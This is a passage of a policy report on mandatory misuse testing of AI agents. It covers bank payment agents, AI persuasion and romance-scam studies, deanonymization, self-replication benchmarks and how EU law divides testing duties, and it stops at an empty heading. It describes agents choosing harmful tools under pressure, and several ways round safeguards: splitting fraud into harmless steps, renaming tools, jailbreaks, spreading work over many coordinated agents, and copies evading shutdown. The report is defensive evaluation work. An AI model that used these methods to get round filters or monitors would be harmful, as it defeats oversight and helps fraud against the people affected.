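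The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for finance, published twelve recommended practices in October. It dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). It also wants firms to set risk-based conditions under which an agent must ask a person for approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The practices would become binding only if national supervisors adopted them.

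In the United States, the rules that matter most for misuse predate AI agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) bases test tasks on several of them, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's ban on fraud and manipulation, the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on spoofing in derivatives markets, and the rule on money-laundering controls from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. A firm bound by these rules has good reason to test whether its agent would break them, though none of them mentions testing agents. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives malicious misuse relatively little attention.

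Four kinds of existing duty imply some of the tests discussed here.

| Existing duty | Test it implies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Does the agent do its intended job reliably, and still do so after a change? | Harmful tasks outside the intended job |
| Market abuse | Do order checks and surveillance stop manipulation and insider trading? | High prices that agents sustain without an agreement |
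| Money laundering | Do identity checks and payment monitoring catch criminals? | Payments that look normal at each of several banks |
| Operational resilience | Can the service survive an attack or a supplier's failure? | Fraud through a service that is working normally |

All four apply to supervised firms. No financial supervisor oversees a launderer who runs his own agent on a general model, or the company that trained the model. Financial regulation will therefore not lead to capability tests for laundering and false accounts, however strictly supervisors apply it.

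UK Finance (2025), the British industry's trade association, argues against adding rules early, because regulators don't yet understand the technology well enough and could slow useful products. That argument is stronger against detailed rules on how to build agents than against a duty to test them, because testing would supply some of the missing understanding. Legal 500 reports that in a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, though only 2% had any with broad autonomy. For their most important third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. Firms may therefore be relying on misuse tests that nobody has asked the vendor to run.

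### A payments agent at a mid-sized bank

A hypothetical bank with 400,000 customers deploys an agent to open accounts, add payees and make payments. Staff also use it to investigate payments that the bank's monitoring has held. The numbers below, including the pass marks, are invented. The agent can't trade, so the bank can skip tests for market manipulation and insider trading and run four misuse tests.

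**False accounts.** Testers submit 300 applications from invented people and 300 from genuine applicants whose documents are hard to check, such as recent immigrants. The bank passes if at most three of the false accounts ever send a payment and at least 285 of the genuine applicants get an account. A criminal who applies 10,000 times at a 1% success rate would still get 100 accounts, so the bank must also stop any batch of linked applications before it reaches twenty applications.

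**Account takeover.** Testers start with a customer's stolen password and try 300 times to get the agent to pay someone new, changing their story whenever it refuses. As in FinVault, they check the bank's records to see whether each attempt succeeded. The agent passes only if every attempt fails. If criminals attacked as the testers do, that result would show with 95% confidence that their success rate is below 1%. Criminals may find better methods, so the agent should also be unable to pay a new payee more than £250 unless the customer confirms the payment on their own phone. This fits the Mills Review's view, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it, that customers should be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable.

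In the laundering test, the testers control 50 accounts and £1 million of pretend money in a copy of the bank's systems, filled with artificial customers. They use the strongest agent they can get, with its refusals removed, to move the money out through the bank's agent. To pass, the bank's staff must freeze the accounts before more than £50,000 has left and be able to trace at least 90% of what did leave. The bank must also hold no more than one in 1,000 ordinary payments, which at 200,000 payments a day means 200 for staff to check. A detector with the 15% false-alarm rate from the trading experiment would flag 30,000 a day.

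To test whether staff can abuse the agent, twenty testers with ordinary employees' logins spend a week trying to make it release held payments or raise a customer's limit. The bank passes only if none of them can do either without a second person's approval, and if every attempt leaves a record that they can't alter and that reaches another team within an hour.

The bank should repeat the tests when the model, the tools or the payment limits change. But the laundering test covers only one bank. Money that leaves in small amounts may look innocent to each bank that receives it, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can address. A supervisor could run the exercise across several banks at once, with the same pretend money, and measure how long they take to recognise the transfers as one scheme.

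## Which capabilities for deceiving, persuading and tracking people should be tested?

Agents should be tested for three abilities: persuading people on a large scale, including through coordinated false accounts; carrying out scams and impersonation from first contact to payment; and finding, identifying or following a person using scattered public information. Banks can reject a forged passport, but they can do much less when a scammer persuades a customer to send money. All three abilities are hard to test because the targets are people. Testers aren't allowed to defraud or stalk anyone, and volunteers may behave differently from people who don't know they are targets.

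### How persuasive are the models?

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that researchers at Oxford, two other universities and UK AISI released in June 2026 and have since revised. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

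| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It lost its lead only when the experimenters made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once.

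The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People also mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false. A test for misuse should therefore measure how well an agent persuades people of something untrue, and the testers should give participants a full explanation afterwards.

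In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p, more than three times as much.

Few developers could repeat all this before every release. Counting an agent's checkable claims might serve as a quick first test, but only for arguments about policy. Developers would learn little from it about whether an agent can win a lonely person's trust.

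### Would it work in an election or a market?

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the conversation.

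Reaching voters is a bigger obstacle than their forgetting. If a campaign got 2% of voters to sit through such a conversation and the experimental effect carried over in full, average opinion across the electorate would move by about a quarter of a point at first and by 0.04 of a point after ten months. If it reached 40% of voters, the shifts would be about 5 points and 0.8 of a point. Getting people to talk for 14 minutes is difficult when nobody is paying them, and most voters are busy and already have opinions. Changing people's attitudes also may not change how they vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information did less to move people to political action.

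Other evidence suggests that the effect could carry over outside experiments. The donations were real, though small. The AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten policy issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-written makes them less persuasive. Even if the effect fades over time, this matters little when the conversation takes place the evening before the vote.

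A disappointed customer can stop buying, but a voter may never find out that a claim was false. In both markets and elections, rivals can use the same models, so their efforts to persuade may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers would then gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

Reach matters so much that it needs its own test, one that uses coordinated false accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one conversation at a time, though they refer to reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold conversations with the public. A tester could build a copy of a social network, with the platform's usual detection running and paid volunteers as readers. The agent would be told to promote one message through as many accounts as it can keep active for a month. It would be scored on how many people it engages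 before the platform removes the accounts, and on the cost per person. An agent that writes very good posts could still fail if its accounts behave so similarly that the platform detects them.

### From first contact to payment

In romance-baiting scams, criminals contact strangers, build intimacy over weeks, and press them to put money into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, which consist mostly of scripted text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, but they knew of no scam that AI ran from end to end. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and senior specialists handled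 the payment stage themselves.

Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust stage. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

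With so few people, this is only a first indication. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, and real scammers would probably have done better. The two partners recommended different apps, which may have differed in appeal. The volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners every day, so the experiment didn't test first contact, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. On the other hand, the model is far less capable than those of late 2026.

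First contact has also been tested in a trial, though an old one. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) sent deceptive e-mails to 101 recruited participants. Generic scam e-mails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for personalised e-mails written by human experts, 54% for those written by an AI, and 56% for those written by an AI with human help. The results mainly show that tailored messages work better than generic ones. The AI matched the experts without their labour, which matters most to someone who wants to send a hundred thousand e-mails.

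Neither study follows a victim through to a payment, and multiplying their success rates would be unreliable because they used different people and different requests. A better test would give several hundred consenting volunteers £100 each, warn them that someone may try to trick them out of it within three months, and refund any losses. Testers would record how much the agent collects, at which stage people drop out, and how often a human has to step in. The warning would put volunteers on guard, so the result would probably understate the danger. The test can stop once the money reaches the agent's account, because the laundering tests for finance should cover hiding it.

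The ability to impersonate a particular person needs a separate test. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that brief video calls with a swapped face were already routine. With everyone's permission, testers could have an agent imitate a manager's voice or face and ask real colleagues for a payment or a password. They should also include genuine calls from the manager to count how often colleagues mistake a real call for a fake.

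Safeguard tests in this area have to cover whole relationships. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which detected none of them because the messages were friendly and supportive and contained little that a filter would flag. A developer that monitors accounts might still notice one customer running two hundred romantic conversations at once, and testers should try to get past that kind of monitoring.

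### Finding and following people

Many people post under invented names and rely on it taking an investigator hours to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with web search could identify such users. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of what was left. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

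Lermen and colleagues warn that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their own names may not have been careful about anonymity. A second test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists, though nobody could confirm the matches for certain. It refused or gave no answer in 22 cases, and a capability test should count refusals and non-answers separately.

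The researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary users even if the success rate doesn't. Suppose a government runs such an agent on 10,000 anonymous critics, and it identifies only 5% of them but names the wrong person in 7.4% of cases, as it did on Hacker News. The government would expose 500 critics and accuse 740 other people, for at most $40,000. A test that reported only the successes would miss more than half of the people harmed.

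A mandatory test should separately score how well an agent can find a named person's anonymous accounts and how well it can identify who wrote an anonymous text. Lermen and colleagues treat these as different threats. A stalker may know a woman's name and want to find her hidden account, while an employer may have an anonymous complaint and want to know who wrote it.

No comparable public test seems to exist for following someone over time. Testers could recruit volunteers who agree to let an agent track their public traces for a month, and measure how often it correctly predicts where they will be the next day. Some volunteers should try to stay hidden, as a person escaping a violent partner would, because results from people who don't mind being found would be weak evidence of how well the agent could track the people whom being found would harm most.

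### Does persuasion belong on the list?

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess if they follow the European Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act (CSET, 2025). The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. The Code also covers risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights in general, so a harm doesn't have to be lethal to count.

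Google also supports testing for manipulation, but with less confidence. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps this threshold but labels it "exploratory" because the research is at an early stage. It recommends against very costly security for such models because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. In a study with human participants, Google DeepMind (2026) measured how well a model manipulates people and how readily it does so.

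OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide responses. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

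OpenAI does not appear to have reversed this decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI's September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. In October, OpenAI reorganised its rules for model behaviour around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. That may affect how its models treat users, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to testing how well they could manipulate people when someone instructs them to.

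Evidence since 2025 makes two of OpenAI's five criteria easier to meet. Persuasion is measurable, and AI's ability to beat professional canvassers at almost no cost per conversation is new. Changes in attitude fade, which supports OpenAI on the last criterion, though an election result or the loss of someone's savings lasts. The main disagreement is about severity. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and a criminal industry of that size would still fall below OpenAI's severity threshold.

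Like Karnofsky's bar for tripwires, that bar is much too high for deciding what to test, though it may be reasonable for deciding when to hold back a model, which is the framework's purpose. Persuasion should therefore be on the testing list. The entries should name deception, false accounts and scams, because a model that is useful for fundraising or for getting patients to take their medicine would also score well on persuasiveness alone.

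### Which deployers should run which tests?

Some of these companies run persuasive agents themselves. Others mainly need to know whether their service stops agents that belong to somebody else.

| Deployer | What to test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Social platform | Networks of false accounts; bulk collection of users' posts | People reached before removal; genuine accounts removed by mistake |
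| Telecoms company | Scam calls and texts; tricking its service agent into handing over a customer's number | Scams delivered per pound spent; numbers handed over |
| Campaign or marketing firm | Orders to its agent to lie or to pose as an ordinary citizen | False claims sent; orders that a second person catches |
| Dating or messaging service | Agent-run accounts that court many users at once | Users engaged before removal; honest users blocked |

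Unlike a bank testing its agent for fraud, a campaign firm testing its agent for persuasion wants a high score, because it is paid to persuade. The firm should have to show that its agent stays truthful even when a client would prefer that it didn't. OpenAI should test its own ban on campaigning, since a firm that breaks the ban has no reason to report it.

Dating services see only the beginning of a scam. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers move promising victims to encrypted apps early, partly to escape detection. The operator of an encrypted app can't read the messages, so it has to test whether it can recognise scammers' accounts from users' reports and from behaviour, such as how many strangers an account writes to.

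False alarms limit what any of these services can do. Suppose 1% of a dating service's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest users. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 honest users. The service should test what happens to honest users after they are flagged, such as how quickly they can prove who they are.

Limiting the length and speed of messages removed the AI's lead over human debaters, but it would probably do little against romance scams. Gressel and colleagues' agent already wrote short messages with pauses and typing errors, and it still won more trust than the humans did. A platform that adopts such a limit should test it against both debating agents and romance-scam agents.

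Publishers of supposedly anonymous text, such as research institutes and platforms that sell their users' posts, should run a re-identification test before releasing it. They could give a current agent a sample of text from people who have consented and count how many of them it identifies. Publishers would need to keep testing unreleased text, because a stronger model next year can search everything already published, and nobody can recall the copies.

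## What should every general agent be tested for, whatever its sector?

Laundering money, breaking into a waterworks and courting two hundred lonely people are very different crimes, but an agent needs some of the same abilities for all of them. It has to keep working while its user is asleep. It often needs accounts and money, and it can do more harm if many copies run at once. A criminal can use a general agent for any of these crimes, meaning one that its maker sells for no particular job. The tests that banks and hospitals run on their own agents won't cover it. Five abilities should therefore be on the list for every general agent:

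- working unattended for long periods;
- obtaining accounts, money and computing power;
- passing identity checks;
- copying itself to new machines;
- coordinating many agents.

An improvement in any of these can increase several kinds of harm at once. The novice in the invoice fraud had a 0.5 chance of opening an account. An agent that raises this to 0.9 makes the fraud 1.8 times as likely to succeed, and it helps similarly with every other scheme that needs an account.

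Honest customers want these abilities too. A small firm, for example, may buy an agent because it can open supplier accounts and run unattended for days. A high score is therefore a good reason to require a safeguard test and the more expensive sector tests before release, rather than to keep the agent off the market.

### Working unattended for long periods

The usual measure is the time horizon, which UK AISI also uses for cyber tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In simplified form, the curve is:

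chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and about 99% of ten-minute tasks. A fraudster who can try again the next day can accept a 50% success rate, but a saboteur who gets only one attempt needs a rate closer to 99%.

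Retrying helps less than these percentages suggest. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it is incapable of the tasks it always failed, retrying can't raise its success rate above about two thirds. A misuser who can choose between schemes has an easier time, because he can pick one that the agent always completes.

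The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

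METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's summary, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

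The length of an agent's horizon alone is a poor guide to how it could be misused. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the horizon doesn't measure the scale that makes mass fraud dangerous. An agent with a one-hour horizon could still send ten thousand fraudulent invoices. The original tasks also lacked opponents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that none involved other autonomous agents and that few punished mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. A fraudster's agent has to deal with suspicious clerks, and one clumsy message can end the scheme.

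Results on real work are also well below what the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that the benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice. The gap may be smaller for crime in one respect, because METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire who doesn't know the project, and an intruder in an unfamiliar network has the same handicap.

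A test for misuse should run the agent on a harmful job in a simulated world for a week and record how much human attention it needs. One criminal can supervise sixty agents if each needs one minute of his time per hour, but only six if each needs ten.

### Accounts, money and identity checks

UK AISI built the main public test of these abilities, RepliBench, to study whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published newer results, so the public figures predate every model released in 2026.

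UK AISI said that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" if they tried to replicate themselves. Its tests use simplified tasks and, where possible, imitation payment services and cloud providers. It claims only that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate itself. A model that did them all might still fail in a real attempt, which requires stringing many actions together without anyone noticing.

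Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves to a new machine and keep their access to it. These results are reassuring about self-replication but less so about misuse, because a fraudster mainly wants the money and the accounts. A mandatory test should report the score for each stage, since an average could hide that an agent is already good at everything a fraudster needs.

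Testers should score an agent's ability to defeat identity checks separately, because many other safeguards depend on those checks. A developer may use them to limit stronger cyber tools to security firms, and a DNA supplier may use them to sell only to laboratories. An agent that can pass as a new customer also helps someone banned for misuse get back into the developer's service. Testers could ask identity-checking firms for permission to submit invented identities, then measure the cost of each account that gets through. They should let the agent hire someone to appear on camera, as a criminal might.

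### Copying itself to new machines

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can put it on rented machines without help, so an agent that makes the first copy helps them little. The agent could help much more once somebody starts shutting those machines down.

Tests should measure how many new copies each copy of an agent sets up, on average, before defenders stop it. If that number is 0.8, an operation that starts with 100 copies will run about 500 in total and then die out. If it is 1.2, there will be more than 600 copies in the tenth generation, and later generations will be larger still. A modest improvement in the agent or a modest lapse by the defenders can therefore turn an operation that would have died out into one that is very hard to stop. RepliBench can't be used to measure this number because it tests tasks separately, without anyone trying to remove the copies.

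A hosted model needs a different test. An agent built on one can copy its scaffold to new machines, but every copy still has to call the developer's servers. The developer can stop all the copies by closing their accounts, so testers should measure how long the developer takes to find accounts that belong to the same operation, including those opened under false names.

### Coordinating many agents

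No standard public test seems to measure how much coordination between agents adds to misuse. This gap is serious because many agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

Testers could give the same harmful task to one agent, to a hundred agents that can't communicate, and to a hundred that can, with the same total budget each time. If the two large groups do equally well, the danger comes from the number of agents, and a limit on accounts or computing power should reduce it. If communication makes a large difference, the developer also needs to look for agents that exchange messages. The test should include a monitor that tries to detect the group, because a hundred agents may divide the work so that none of them does anything suspicious.

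### Tests with openly harmful requests

Some benchmarks give an agent simulated tools and explicitly tell it to do something harmful. An early example, AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), has 110 malicious tasks covering eleven kinds of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. An agent scores well only if it accepts the request and completes the steps. The researchers also used jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's refusals, to see whether an agent remains competent once it complies. Leading models of the time accepted many requests even without a jailbreak.

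A score that combines acceptance with completion doesn't show whether a low-scoring agent refused requests or failed at them. An agent that refuses 70% of requests and completes the rest would score about the same as one that never refuses and fails 70% of the time. AgentHarm therefore reports refusals separately.

Its successors use more realistic settings. SafeArena (2025) has agents operate websites and pairs 250 harmful tasks with 250 harmless ones. OS-Harm (2025) tests agents on a computer desktop and covers hijacking and unsanctioned behaviour as well as misuse. The 2026 benchmarks FinVault and BioSecBench-Refusal apply similar ideas to banks and laboratories.

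In *PropensityBench*, by contrast, nobody in the scenarios wants harm. It has 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. In each, the agent can use a safe tool or a harmful one, and a warning describes what the harmful one would do. The safe tool keeps returning errors. Under pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing harmful tools.

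| Test | Who wants the harm? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | The user | Willingness and ability together, with refusals also counted separately |
| SafeArena | The user | Willingness and ability on websites |
| *PropensityBench* | Nobody | Willingness, since the agent gets the dangerous ability ready-made |
| RepliBench | Nobody; testers set the tasks | Ability at separate parts of self-replication |
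| Time horizon | Nobody; most tasks are ordinary work | Ability at tasks of different lengths |

In PropensityBench, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the experimenters gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names, although the tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same. Someone misusing an agent can name their own tools, so a safeguard test should always include a version with harmless-sounding names.

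### Harmful jobs made of harmless steps

Harmless wording helps even more when someone never mentions the purpose. The tester who beat Tally's safeguards split the fraud into ordinary bookkeeping tasks, and the state-linked attackers of 2025 did much the same with Claude Code. Benchmarks made up only of openly harmful requests can't detect this weakness.

A filter that examines one step at a time can't solve the problem. Suppose a fraud takes twelve steps and the filter has an independent 3% chance of flagging each. It would miss the fraud 69% of the time. It would also flag an honest bookkeeper who needs the same twelve steps 31% of the time, as often as it flags the fraudster. A stricter filter would flag both more often.

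The difference between an honest job and a harmful one usually lies in a fact outside the individual steps, such as whether the supplier ever confirmed its new bank details. A useful test therefore pairs honest and harmful jobs, as the tests for hacking and prescriptions do, but gives both the same steps and puts that fact somewhere the agent or its monitor could find it. The testers should spread the steps over several days and accounts, then count the harmful jobs that get finished and the honest ones that get blocked. If the agent can't see anything that distinguishes the two jobs, someone else has to provide the safeguard, such as a bank that phones the supplier.

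A misuser can also send the difficult but harmless steps of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful steps to a weaker one without such safeguards, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The strong model's developer then never sees a harmful request. Testers should be allowed a second, unguarded model and should measure how much more they achieve when the guarded agent does the difficult parts.

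### Should the tests depend on an agent's level of agency?

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to regulate agency itself. They describe three dimensions:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without human oversight;
- goal persistence, or how doggedly it pursues a goal past obstacles.

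Boddy and Joseph want to measure these dimensions inside the model. A probe, a simple statistical model trained on the larger model's internal activity, would estimate the level of each one, and a controller would adjust that activity until the estimate reached a chosen setting. Regulators could then require a pre-release test of whether an agent stays controllable and within its permitted level when someone tries to push it higher. Boddy and Joseph would also set a ceiling for all agents and lower limits in sensitive domains, so their proposal still treats some sectors differently.

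A limit on agency is attractive because it would also apply to crimes missing from any fixed list of capabilities. A deceptive agent might also find it harder to fool measurements of its internal activity than tests that only watch its output.

However, the proposal leaves out how much an agent can help a criminal, which matters most for misuse. Boddy and Joseph deliberately define agency as separate from intelligence, so two agents with the same level of agency could differ enormously in what they can do for a criminal. A criminal can also supply the missing agency himself. If an agent lacks persistence and stops after one fraudulent letter, a few lines of ordinary code can restart it ten thousand times. A model with almost no agency could still give a weapons team the advice the team lacks.

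Boddy and Joseph aim their proposal mainly at agents that escape human control. This objection has less force there, because an agent's own persistence is much of the danger. But they acknowledge that the probes are still a hypothesis. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could also remove the controls. If the measurements prove reliable, a regulator could use the score for independent operation to decide which agents need the week-long test of unattended work. A low score shouldn't excuse an agent from the other tests.

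## Which tests fall to the developer, the agent builder and the deployer?

No single company can run all the tests described so far. A capability test needs the model without its refusals, a safeguard test needs the finished product, and a test of how soon staff would notice a fraud needs those staff. These are usually at three different companies. Each test should fall to the company that can see the danger and change its cause.

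### What each company can see and change

The developer can switch off a model's refusals for a test, train it further to bring out its full ability, and change it afterwards. The developer also decides who gets access and when. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this gives developers far more influence over misuse than deployers have, and that some dangers are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every agent built on it.

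A stronger reason to give the developer the capability tests is that when a criminal builds his own agent on a general model, the developer's tests for misuse are the only ones anyone will have run. But the developer can't test tools that a customer connects later.

The agent builder chooses the tools, the default permissions and what the agent remembers, so it can test how these work together. But it usually rents the model with the refusals switched on, so it can't run a full capability test. It also has to guess what checks its customers will make.

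The deployer knows what an ordinary request looks like, which data the agent can reach and where its staff cut corners. It can narrow the agent's permissions or have a person approve certain actions. But it knows little about the model, and it sees only the attacks on itself, so a thief who tries forty firms once each will look like a stray mistake to every one of them.

### How EU law divides the roles

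The AI Act places duties on the same three companies, which it calls the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. The duties aimed most directly at misuse fall on providers of the most capable models, who must evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that system providers and deployers have much more general duties, most of which apply only if the system counts as high-risk.

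The builder of a high-risk system must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and tell deployers about them. It must also make the system resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. The Act's list of weaknesses includes tampered training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake, but not a fraud made of harmless-looking steps. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, keep logs and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't require them to look for new ways to misuse an agent. Writing about reliability, Gardhouse and colleagues call it concerning that the law requires so little of the deployer, which has perhaps the most control over an agent in use. The concern applies equally to misuse.

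A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. General agents fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a general-purpose system would be high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The draft is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

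Intended use, even read strictly, is a poor guide to which agents need misuse tests, because no one sells an agent for harmful uses such as stealing phone numbers. The Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so an agent doesn't become high-risk just because it is useful for theft.

A deployer can also become subject to a provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that this may happen when a company uses a general tool such as ChatGPT for a high-risk purpose. The company would then need to know a great deal about a system that somebody else built. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing.

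This would be close to a right to test another company's agent, except that the original provider can opt out by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore use a well-drafted exclusion both to keep its product out of the high-risk category and to avoid having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would have a provider's duties without the access needed to carry them out. This may be fair to a customer who ignored the terms, but it is unfair to the people the agent might harm. A duty to test for misuse should have no such opt-out, at least for known failure modes.

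Article 25(4) of the Act requires the builder of a high-risk system and those who supply its model, tools or services to agree in writing what information and technical access the builder needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt whether contracts alone will produce enough cooperation. The Act already requires model providers to give builders a "good understanding" of a model's abilities and limits, but they could try to satisfy that with a few broad caveats.

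### What builders do in practice

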